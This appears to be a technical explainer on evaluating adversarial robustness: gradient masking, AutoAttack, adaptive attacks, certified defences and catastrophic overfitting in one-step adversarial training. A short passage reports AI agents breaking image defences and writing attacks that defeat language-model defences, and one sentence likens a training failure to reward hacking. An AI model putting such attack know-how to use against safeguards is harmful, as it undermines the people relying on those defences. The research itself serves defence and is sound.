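*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* reports the same effect in text classifiers, where attackers swap words or change letters. A model that classifies film reviews kept 20.4% accuracy under one word-swapping attack and 20.1% under a letter-changing one. Rescaling its logits to make it overconfident raised these figures to 59.3% and 65.6% without changing its labels for ordinary reviews. Making the model extremely underconfident raised them less, to 25.2% and 32.2%. Calibrating the model, by rescaling its logits until its confidence matched how often it was right,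 removed most of the apparent robustness.

Overconfidence can also defeat gradient-free attacks that rely on changes in the output probabilities. If the probability of the true class stays at almost exactly 100%, the attacker can't tell which changes to the input are helping. Such a black-box attack may therefore fail along with PGD, and comparing the two wouldn't reveal the masking.

These results also cast doubt, at least for text, on Danskin's Descent Direction, the corrected training method of Latorre and colleagues. Models trained with it were almost 100% confident in nearly every answer. The researchers traced this confidence to a step that normalises gradients. When they added only that step to ordinary training, accuracy under the word-swapping attack rose from 20.4% to 53.0%.

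### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to avoid these failures without any tuning by the user. It combines four attacks:

- APGD with cross-entropy.
- APGD with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that causes a mistake.
- Square, a black-box random search that makes up to 5,000 queries for each image.

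APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the box. In a run of 100 steps, it first checks its progress after 22 steps and then at shorter and shorter intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best point it has found.

The scale-invariant loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

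DLR = −(z_y − z_w) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the true class, z_w is the highest logit of any wrong class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. For logits (2, 0, −2) with the true class first, DLR is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying these logits by 100 gives −200/400, which is also −0.5. Like the margin that Robey and colleagues use, DLR is positive only when the model's prediction is wrong. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets one chosen class.

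The choice of loss mattered more than the choice of step size. Across 43 models, APGD reduced average accuracy to 54.0% with the cross-entropy loss and 48.5% with the DLR loss. With a well-chosen fixed step size, the averages were 54.8% and 50.5%, respectively.

Targeting particular classes can also lower measured accuracy. One model from *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* had 62.0% accuracy when APGD with the DLR loss searched for any wrong label, and 56.3% when it targeted nine wrong labels separately. The earlier agreement between PGD and SPSA was good evidence against masking, but both attacks had probably missed adversarial examples for several percent of the test inputs.

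Any of the four attacks can fail badly when used alone. The table shows Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 defences, with ε at 0.031 or 8/255. One defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change to the image can make the output jump. Another, by Pang and colleagues, replaces cross-entropy with a different training loss. The other two are the overconfident model of Atzmon and colleagues and a defence by Chan and colleagues.

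| Defence | Unaltered images | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

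FAB had no effect at all on k-winners-take-all, and Square, which uses no gradients, did best. This is the black-box warning sign again.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test over 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 models without random components, all but one had lower accuracy under AutoAttack than the original paper reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The remaining model's accuracy was 0.03 points higher under AutoAttack than in the original evaluation, which had used a version of PGD with 180 restarts.

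Croce and Hein, who introduced AutoAttack, recommend it as a minimum test and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack. Its settings are the same for every defence, so a defence may have a weakness that none of its four attacks exploits. Researchers who know what the test contains may also unintentionally pick designs that happen to do well on it.

### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets. Few evaluations of new defences included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had passed an adaptive evaluation by their own designers. They substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13 and found that most added no robustness. They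 had chosen the defences to illustrate different ideas and reported every result, so they hadn't simply picked weak ones.

A common fault was reusing an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the original papers and needed no new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues start with plain gradient descent on the complete defence and try something more complicated only if that fails. When a defence has many parts, they look for the one or two that matter.

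Much of the work of testing a defence goes into choosing the loss for the attack to maximise. Some of the original evaluations used a loss that might not peak at an adversarial example, even if the box contained one. Neither more steps nor a better optimiser can fix this. Against defences that detect adversarial examples, Tramèr and colleagues often took an ordinary image from another class and altered the image under attack until the network's internal responses to the two matched, which leaves a detector that examines those responses little basis for telling them apart.

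The designers of all but one of the defences acknowledged that the attack worked, and the designers of the remaining one didn't reply. No single attack would have worked on all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They also say that some of the ideas may still have merit, but that a claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive evaluation.

That looked less certain five years later, when *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents, language models that can write and run code, could break image defences on their own. Together, the agents broke 37% of the real-world defences and 87% of the simplified ones written as course exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%.

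An earlier version of the paper, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), describes the tests, which covered 51 real-world implementations and 24 exercises. An agent received the defence's code and 1,000 images, and it counted as breaking the defence if it cut accuracy to less than half the normal figure. The best agent on real-world code at that point got 31 of the 51 defences running in a usable form and found a way to compute gradients for 22, but broke only 11.

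Obfuscated gradients were one of the main obstacles for the agents. One agent used the sum of the pixel values to make up a gradient for an operation that had none, which doesn't help find adversarial examples. When a gradient existed but wasn't useful, the agents never worked out how to fix it. Other failures had nothing to do with robustness. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version didn't have.

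These figures date from 2025 and probably understate what agents can do now. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have since written attacks on language models that outperform more than 30 existing ones. Defences for language models have also failed as earlier image defences did. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12 of them failed under adaptive evaluation.

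### What a proof adds and what it costs

Certified robustness is the share of test images for which a verifier has proved that no adversarial example exists within the limit. Such a proof covers every attack within that limit, including those not yet invented, so it holds whether or not the gradient is masked.

Because exact proofs are practical only for small networks, most methods solve an easier problem that allows for everything the network could do and also for some things it couldn't. Suppose two units in a network both output the same pixel value, which can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The final score is the first unit minus the second, plus 0.1, and a positive score gives the right label. The true score is always 0.1, but a simple verifier that tracks only the range of each unit has to allow for the first being 0.4 while the second is 0.6. That would give a score of −0.1, so the verifier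 can't certify the image. Uesato and colleagues describe methods that train the network so that the answer to the easier problem stays close to the true one.

This can work very well on simple data. One of the nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein compared came with a proof that at least 93.32% of the test digits are robust at ε = 0.3. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, the highest of the nine.

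A warning sign can show that an attack missed some adversarial examples, but not how many. On the same model, Square alone reduced accuracy to 93.97%, while the best gradient attack reduced it only to 94.88%. It is a warning sign when a black-box attack beats white-box attacks, yet the proof shows that nearly all of this model's measured robustness was real.

CIFAR-10 is much harder, and in 2020 Croce and Hein judged that provable defences couldn't yet compete there with adversarial training when ε is large. One alternative is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. This makes proofs possible for large networks, but the network has to run many times for every image. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the changes that smoothing can certify against are also typically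 smaller than those a person would fail to notice.

A proof applies only to the threat model it assumes. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes adaptive attacks on certified defences, including the Shadow Attack, which makes changes that exceed the certified limit but are still hard to see. It can lead the classifier to issue a certificate for a wrong label. The certificate is mathematically valid, because it guarantees only that small further changes to the altered picture won't change the label.

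## What happens to the loss surface when the training attack takes only one or two steps?

A weak attack does more harm in training than in testing. In testing, it only makes a finished network look more robust than it is. But training changes the weights to lower the loss that the attack finds, and one way to lower that loss is to make the weak attack fail while stronger attacks would still succeed.

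### Two ways to lower the training loss

Let φ(θ) again be the worst-case loss in one image's box. The trainer sees a lower figure:

training loss = φ(θ) − s(θ)

Here s(θ) is the attack's shortfall, which Uesato and colleagues call obscurity. Training can reduce the left-hand side by lowering φ, which removes adversarial examples. It can also raise s, which makes the attack miss adversarial examples that still exist. The weight update depends only on the difference between φ and s, so it doesn't distinguish between these two changes. Uesato and colleagues warned that researchers who keep their best-scoring designs may end up with masked ones, and training makes the same kind of selection at every update.

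A one-step attack is easy to defeat without removing adversarial examples, because it tries only one corner of the box and the loss has to be low only there. Defeating PGD this way is harder, because the gradients have to point the wrong way at every step, and from a different starting point each time if the starts are random.

Take a classifier with two classes and one input, which an attacker can change by any δ from −1 to 1. With two classes, the label is wrong whenever the loss is above ln 2, about 0.69. Compare a straight loss with a curved one:

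straight: 0.4 + 0.4δ

curved: 0.4 + 0.4 sin(πδ)

Both losses start at 0.4 and have a maximum of 0.8, so both have adversarial examples. On the straight loss, a full step lands at δ = 1, where the loss is 0.8 and the answer is wrong. The curved loss also slopes upward at the start, so a full step again lands at δ = 1. But sin(π) is zero, so the loss there is still 0.4 and the answer is correct. A one-step attack therefore reaches half as high a loss on the curved loss as on the straight one, although the worst case is the same.

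PGD with steps of 0.25 succeeds. The loss is 0.68 at δ = 0.25 and 0.8 at δ = 0.5, where the slope is zero and PGD stops. The true class has a probability of only 45% there, so the model's prediction is wrong.

Croce and Hein found that step size also matters. Two steps of size 1 move δ to 1 and then back to 0, where the loss is again 0.4, but with a step size of 0.5 the attack reaches the peak on its first step.

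Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) formalised the general argument in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. If a network is flexible enough, one-step training has at least two very different global minima. At one, no point in the box has a high loss. At the other, which they call "degenerate", high-loss points exist but the one-step attack doesn't reach them. They liken this to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designer didn't intend. The argument shows that the degenerate minimum exists, but not that training will reach it.

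### Measuring how far the loss bends

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the bending with a quantity called the local linearity measure:

γ(ε, x) = max | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇ₓL(x) |, over every δ in the ε-box

The last two terms subtract the straight-line prediction from the gradient at the image, so γ is the largest error in that prediction anywhere in the box. For the straight loss above, γ is zero. For the curved one, the gradient at δ = 0 is 0.4π, so the predicted loss at δ = 1 is 0.4 + 0.4π, or about 1.66, while the actual loss is 0.4. The error grows all the way to the edge of the box, so γ is 0.4π, or about 1.26.

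If the attacker could move the input by only 0.25, γ would be 0.03, and a single full step would land at δ = 0.25, the highest point within reach. The same curve can therefore defeat a one-step attack when the box is large but not when it is small.

Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class, so an error of γ in the loss corresponds to a factor of e^γ in that probability. The straight-line prediction of the probability is wrong by at most about 10% when γ is 0.1, but can be wrong by a factor of about 22,000 when γ is 10.

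Qin and colleagues also prove that

L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + |δ · ∇ₓL(x)| + γ(ε, x)

for every δ in the box. If the right-hand side always stays below ln 2, the image has no adversarial example. The converse doesn't hold, since a large γ doesn't mean that every gradient attack will fail. The curved loss has a γ of 1.26, and small steps still find its peak.

Measuring γ for a real network requires searching for the point with the largest error, and Qin and colleagues used 50 gradient steps to do this. They could have missed a point with a larger error, so a measured γ is a lower bound, and a large value is more conclusive than a small one.

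### Accuracy that rises under attack

The first sign that one-step training could go wrong was a network that classified attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on FGSM examples, and it correctly labelled 76.6% of unaltered images but 88.7% of images that FGSM had altered by up to 8/255.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" describes label leaking, in which a network learns to read the true label from the change an attack makes to an image. A network can learn this from FGSM because the attack uses the true label to compute its gradient, then changes the image in a simple, predictable way. The paper counts a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it. In the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained earlier,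 79 of 10,000 test labels leaked at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed, because the attack still caused many more errors than the leak prevented.

Kurakin and colleagues found that label leaking disappeared with one-step attacks that don't use the true label, such as a step toward the class the network gives the lowest probability. But *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports leaking even when the attack doesn't use the true label, and argues that leaking is a natural result of adversarial training.

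Avoiding the leak didn't make the network robust. Kurakin and colleagues trained their main ImageNet network with the least-likely-class attack, and it kept only 3.0% accuracy under a multi-step version of the same attack. Under the basic iterative method at ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 23.5%, slightly below an ordinary network's 26.4%. They also noticed that training with a fixed ε gave robustness only to changes of exactly that size, so they drew a random ε for each image.

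He, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network infers the label from the perturbation in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. They gave each CIFAR-10 image a random label and ran FGSM with that label. The attack is supposed to make the given label less likely, so a normal network should predict it less than 10% of the time. A network that had lost its robustness during FGSM training at ε = 16/255 predicted the random label more than 90% of the time. At ε = 8/255, the figure reached about 40%.

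Step size mattered in much the same way as on the curved loss. For one test image, small steps along the FGSM direction could fool the network, while steps close to the full ε made it predict whichever label the attack had used.

He and colleagues also traced much of this behaviour to specific parts of the network. One network trained at 8/255 had 99.3% accuracy under FGSM and 0.1% under PGD. Removing a single channel from its first layer cut its FGSM accuracy to 13.0% but barely changed its accuracy on unaltered images.

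### Gradients worse than a random direction

Tramèr and colleagues showed that one-step training also damages the gradient itself, which could still be useful if the network merely recognised FGSM examples. They compared the ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues, which had trained on the least-likely-class attack, with an ordinary network of the same design.

On the ordinary network, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found, compared with only 7% on the adversarially trained network. The cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. After adversarial training, the loss curved sharply near each image, so the gradient pointed in an unhelpful direction. The loss surface hadn't become flat, since the average gradient was larger than before training.

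Tramèr and colleagues then tried to get away from this curved region by taking a random step first. Their attack moves every pixel value by ε/2 in a random direction, and then takes one gradient step of ε/2 from there. They compared its error rates with those of the plain one-step attack and an attack with two gradient steps, with ε at 16/256:

| Attack | Ordinary network | One-step adversarial training |
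|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

Starting with a gradient step worked better than starting with a random step on the ordinary network, but worse on the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's gradient at the image was therefore misleading.

The trained network also showed the black-box warning sign. One-step examples made on a different, undefended network raised its error rate to 36.3%, compared with 26.6% for examples made on the trained network itself. The trained network's examples were also weaker against an undefended Inception v4, where they caused a 31.1% error rate, compared with 39.2% for examples from the ordinary network. So training had made the attack produce weaker examples, and hadn't simply made the network resistant to strong ones.

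If the incentive argument is right, masking should decrease when the network can't influence the attack. Tramèr and colleagues tested this by taking some of the adversarial training examples from other networks with fixed weights. The one-step attack had reached 7% of the iterative attack's loss, but it reached 13% on one network trained this way and 18% on another. Two gradient steps again did better than a random step followed by a gradient step. Although masking decreased, these networks were still about as vulnerable to white-box iterative attacks as before, presumably because an example made for another network is rarely the worst one for the network in training.

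Adding the random step to the training attack wasn't enough either. An MNIST network trained this way had over 90% accuracy against that attack, but 18.0% against 20-step PGD.

### Does training favour masking, or just fail to prevent it?

*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) compared how much FGSM and PGD raised the loss over the course of training. At first, both raised it by about the same amount. Later, PGD raised it much more, as the loss surface became sharply curved near the images. The incentive argument predicts this, but the comparison doesn't establish that the added curvature lowered the training loss.

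*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) suggests that a network trained on a one-step attack can at first lose its robustness without lowering its training loss. Pan trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples at 8/255, saving its weights and a running average of them every 100 batches. The network suddenly lost its robustness, but the version with averaged weights kept it. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the training attack along the way. For weights saved after the collapse, this move removed 69% to 77% of the robustness to ten-step PGD, while the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting value and was no lower at the end.

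Pan concludes that the weights drift because the training loss does almost nothing to prevent it. The same thing happens with a variant of the curved loss, 0.4 + a sin(πδ), where the weight a can be anything from 0 to 0.4. A full step always reaches a loss of 0.4, while the worst-case loss is 0.4 + a, so one-step training does nothing to keep a small. With steps of 0.25, the attack reaches 0.4 + a, and training pushes a down.

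This claim is weaker than saying that training rewards masking, but both could be true at different stages. The network of He and colleagues had 50.0% accuracy under FGSM while it was still robust and 99.3% after it lost that robustness, so its loss on FGSM examples almost certainly fell a great deal eventually. Either way, the remedy is an attack that finds the hidden peak in the loss.

Slightly stronger attacks may not reveal the collapse. After it, Pan's network appeared to have 86% accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255, although ten-step PGD broke it. Someone who tested the network with the three-step attack would have concluded that its robustness had improved.

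### When one step is enough

Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM, a one-step attack, could be reasonable for training at small ε, although their FGSM-trained network had no resistance to PGD at 8/255. In a small enough box, the loss is often close to linear, so FGSM and PGD find similar examples.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at every ε from 1/255 to 16/255 to find where one-step FGSM training stops working. Plain FGSM training did about as well as ten-step PGD training up to 6/255. At 8/255, the FGSM-trained network had 0.02% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts, compared with 50.04% for ten-step training.

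The perturbation size at which FGSM training fails depends on the data. On SVHN, a dataset of house number photos, all the training methods tested did about equally well up to 4/255, but FGSM training had failed by 8/255. On ImageNet, FGSM training still worked at 6/255, with 20.6% robust accuracy.

Mądry and colleagues attributed the failure to FGSM producing such a restricted set of examples that the network can overfit them. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) similarly attributes it to the limited directions of a one-step attack. One version of this explanation is that FGSM examples always lie at corners of the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested it by running ten-step PGD and then moving each result to a corner. Training on these examples gave 50.64% robust accuracy, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training.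 Picking a good corner therefore seems to matter more than including points inside the box.

### One, two, four, eight and sixteen steps

Qin and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on the number of steps. They trained the same network, a Wide-ResNet-28-10, on CIFAR-10 with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 PGD steps per update, all at ε = 8/255, and measured γ on the training images throughout.

They tested the finished networks with a much stronger attack than any used in training. Like the BETA attack of Robey and colleagues, it maximised the margin for each wrong class separately. It used 200 steps and 20 random restarts.

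| Training steps | Order of magnitude of γ | Unaltered images | Under strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

Increasing the training attack from two steps to four reduced γ by a factor of about 100 and raised robust accuracy from zero to 46%. Going from four steps to 16 added only 0.23 percentage points. That difference could easily be chance, since there is only one figure for each setting and no measure of variation between runs.

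The networks trained with one or two steps lost accuracy on unaltered images and gained no robustness. Their accuracy of around 84% wouldn't have alerted anyone to the lack of robustness, since it is within a few points of the robust networks' accuracy.

Plots of the loss around one test image, a deer, look jagged after one- or two-step training. When a 50-step attack was run on a network trained with two steps, the perturbations it found resembled random noise, which Qin and colleagues regard as a common sign of obfuscated gradients. They also repeated the one- and two-step training on a slightly narrower network, a Wide-ResNet-28-8. Robust accuracy was again 0.0%, while accuracy on unaltered images was 88.45% and 76.63%.

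The table alone doesn't show that the bending caused the failure, because a weak training attack could separately cause both a high γ and poor robustness. But when Qin and colleagues trained the narrower network to keep γ low, still with only two steps, it reached 44.50% under the strong attack. Two gradient steps per update can evidently be enough if something else keeps the loss from bending.

The low γ of the other networks makes their 46% more believable, since gradients guide an attack well when the loss is nearly linear. It doesn't prove the 46% is right, because γ and the accuracy both come from gradient searches. Qin and colleagues suspected that even standard adversarial training might leave some masking. Between their weakest and strongest attacks, accuracy fell by 5.64 points for a network trained against a many-step attack and by 2.18 points for one trained to keep γ low. Part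 of that drop could come from the strongest attack's separate search for each wrong class.

### Why there is no fixed threshold

Later work has repeatedly reproduced the failure of one-step training at ε = 8/255, but has not always reproduced the failure of two-step training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with a two-step attack at the same ε, and it was almost as robust as the one they trained with ten steps. The table compares their results with those of Qin and colleagues. The ± figures are standard deviations over five training runs.

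| Experiment | ε | Two-step training | Training with more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 8/255 | 0.0% | 46.1% (16 steps) |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 48.4% ± 0.4 | 50.0% ± 0.8 (10 steps) |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16/255 | 9.9% ± 14.0 | 33.2% ± 0.5 (10 steps) |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion, SVHN, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 47.3% ± 0.3 | 52.1% ± 0.5 (10 steps) |
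| Andriushchenko and Flammarion, SVHN, ResNet-18 | 12/255 | 14.3% ± 13.3 | 38.3% ± 0.4 (10 steps) |

The two groups used different test attacks, but that can't plausibly explain the difference between 48% and zero. Two-step training also fails in the newer experiments, at a larger ε. The very large standard deviations there suggest that some runs kept their robustness while others, differing only in random seed, lost most or all of it.

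Andriushchenko and Flammarion point to several differences between their training and that of Qin and colleagues. Their learning rate rose and then fell over 30 epochs, or passes through the training images, so training may have ended before the collapse. Qin and colleagues trained for 110 epochs, at least on the narrower network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also took plain sign steps of ε/2 from the original image, while Qin and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of each value's step to its recent gradients.

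The step size may matter too. Qin and colleagues describe a step size of 0.1 for their CIFAR-10 training, more than three times the ε of 0.031. Adam's first step moves each pixel value by about the full step size, so projection would leave nearly all of them at the edge of their range. Similarly, two steps of 1 missed the peak of the curved loss, while two steps of 0.5 found it. But large steps can't be the whole explanation, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion also got 48.1% with two steps of ε from a random start. Neither paper establishes which difference matters most.

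The effect of step size is clearer for one-step attacks. Wong and colleagues started FGSM from a random point in the allowed perturbation range and found that robust accuracy fell to 0% when they trained with steps larger than 11/255 at ε = 8/255. Plain FGSM is just as sensitive. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion reduced its step from 8/255 to 7/255, robust accuracy rose from 36.4% to 45.4%, even though they stopped both kinds of run early to avoid a collapse in robust accuracy.

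Increasing the attack's step size can improve robustness up to a point, then destroy it. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) examined ATTA, which starts each attack from the perturbation it found for the same image in the previous epoch. As the step size grew, the attack's loss came closer to that of ten-step PGD and the trained network became more robust, but beyond a certain size, robust accuracy fell to nearly 0%. Images with large gradients were the most likely to cause this collapse. At ε = 12/255, training only on those images led to collapse with steps of 15/255 or 18/255, while training only on images with small gradients did not.

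The role of network size is less certain. Tramèr and colleagues assume a very flexible network in their formal argument, and Qin and colleagues used wide ones. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the same failure in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, trained with FGSM at 10/255, so a small network can also mask its gradient.

*Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) states that multi-step training avoids the collapse if it uses enough steps. He et al. report that collapse can still occur when the steps are few or large, and *SORA* (2026) describes it as a general problem of adversarial training that is more common with a single step. The number of steps needed therefore depends at least on ε, the step size and the data. A run that avoids collapse can still be poorly tuned. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite another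 group's three-step training, which did not collapse but reached only 32.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, well below their own two-step result.

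## Why does single-step training lose its robustness so suddenly?

Networks trained on a single-step attack often become fairly robust at first, then lose nearly all of that robustness within an epoch. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting in a 2020 paper showing that single-step training could work far better than most researchers thought. Researchers have since documented the collapse in detail, but they still don't agree on what starts it.

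### FGSM with a random start

Wong and colleagues changed FGSM training in two ways. Their attack first moves each pixel value to a random point in its allowed range. It then takes one signed step of 10/255, slightly more than the ε of 8/255, and clips the result. A pixel with a random offset of +3/255 and a negative gradient ends at an offset of −7/255.

The table shows their CIFAR-10 results. The test attack was 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

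| Training attack | Unaltered images | Under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image itself, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

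All of these runs used lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, techniques from a competition in fast training. With a shorter schedule, random-start FGSM reached 45% robust accuracy in six minutes. Seven-step PGD training with the same techniques took 17 minutes to reach that accuracy, and the original PGD training code took almost three and a half days on the same hardware. On ImageNet, random-start FGSM training took 12 hours on four graphics processors and reached 43% robust accuracy at ε = 2/255.

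Wong and colleagues describe their method as being as effective as PGD training. That is true against the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published, but Wong and colleagues' own PGD run scored 4.6 points higher than their method. Still, the method's robustness was real, at least on simple data. They trained two small MNIST networks, one with each method, and checked them with an exact solver at ε = 0.1. The solver proved that 96.8% of the test digits were robust for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one.

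The two rows with 0.00% are cases of catastrophic overfitting. In these runs, accuracy under PGD dropped to zero over a couple of epochs, even on the training images, while the network stayed robust to FGSM. Running five-step PGD on one batch of training images after each epoch takes little computation and catches the problem, so training can stop if accuracy suddenly falls. Stopping early gave the plain FGSM network 38.86% robust accuracy, but only 71.14% accuracy on unaltered images, because training had ended too soon.

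Catastrophic overfitting is different from robust overfitting, a slow decline in robustness on test images that also affects multi-step training. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) measured a fall in test accuracy from 56.8% to 48.6% on CIFAR-10 under the same kind of attack used in training. Accuracy on the training images did not show this decline.

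### Why the random start helps, up to a point

Wong and colleagues thought plain FGSM failed because its changes lacked variety. It changes every value by exactly ε, so a network might learn to resist only changes of that size. When they ran PGD on a collapsed network, the changes PGD found did tend to lie further inside the box than they do on a robust network. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion got equally good results when they trained only on PGD examples moved to the corners of the box, which counts against this explanation.

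They suggest that the random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. For a step of size α, the root-mean-square change per pixel value is at most

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/6ε)

and for images with thousands of values it is very close to this. With ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, it comes to about 7.1/255. With α = 16/255 it is the full 8/255, since clipping then leaves every value at the edge of its range wherever it started. This is the random-start setting that collapsed. A shorter perturbation stays closer to the image, where the straight-line approximation behind FGSM is more accurate. If that is what matters, randomness shouldn't be necessary, and it wasn't: plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 did about as well as the random-start version when both stopped early.

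So the random start mostly raises the ε at which FGSM training fails. On CIFAR-10, it raised the largest ε at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. It may not help on every dataset. On ImageNet at 6/255, FGSM training collapsed after three epochs with the random start but not without it, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't have the computing time to repeat this with different random seeds.

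### The collapse at close range

Measurements taken once per epoch make the collapse look instantaneous. In one CIFAR-10 run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, FGSM had solved the inner problem well, with the average loss under PGD never more than 5% higher than under FGSM. In the same epoch, the cosine similarity between the gradient at each image and the gradient at a random point in its box fell from 0.95 to 0.05. The similarity was 0.85 before any training, so a network with random weights already has a fairly straight loss, which helps explain why FGSM training goes well early on.

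In November 2026, Pan recorded the collapse much more closely in a ResNet-18 trained with ordinary FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. It happened between epochs 19 and 21 with each of three random seeds. The table gives measurements taken 100 batches apart, before and after the collapse.

| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 73% | 80% |
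| Cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction | 0.82 | 0.00 |

In another run, with weights saved every 25 batches, most of the drop took 75 batches.

The rise in ordinary accuracy makes sense if the attack has stopped working. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images by several points. Once FGSM no longer finds damaging changes, the network is in effect training on slightly noisy ordinary images, and its accuracy on unaltered images recovers. Someone who watched only the training attack and ordinary accuracy would think the run had improved. Gradient masking would also have misled anyone who tested the network with three-step PGD, which measured robust accuracy at 86%.

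The collapse is less sudden than it looks. Over the 200 to 300 batches before accuracy fell, the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions declined from 0.79 to 0.32. *SORA* reports a similar warning in the cosine between the gradients before and after the attack step, which began to drop about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated.

Individual images also become vulnerable at different times. Pan followed 1,000 validation images. Of those on which the network resisted attacks at the start, 16% became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. In these early cases, the true class tended to have only a small lead over the next-highest class. Images became vulnerable in a broadly similar order in a second training run, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

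The decline probably speeds up because of feedback. As FGSM gets weaker, its examples do less to keep the network robust. The loss can then become more curved, which weakens FGSM further. PGD training interrupts this cycle because its later steps can still find inputs with high loss.

### Drift along a flat path

The feedback explains why robustness disappears so quickly, but not what starts the decline. Pan suggests that there may be no specific trigger, and that the weights drift out of the robust region because the training loss barely changes as they move.

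The main evidence is the straight-line experiment described earlier, in which moving from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones removed most of the robustness but changed the training loss by at most 7.5%. The steepest drop in robustness began 60% to 80% of the way along the line. The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under ten-step PGD throughout the collapse.

Gradient descent corrects a change in the weights only if the change raises the loss, so random variation between batches can carry the weights along a flat path, where the loss barely changes. Pan argues that the average stays behind because random movements in different directions cancel out.

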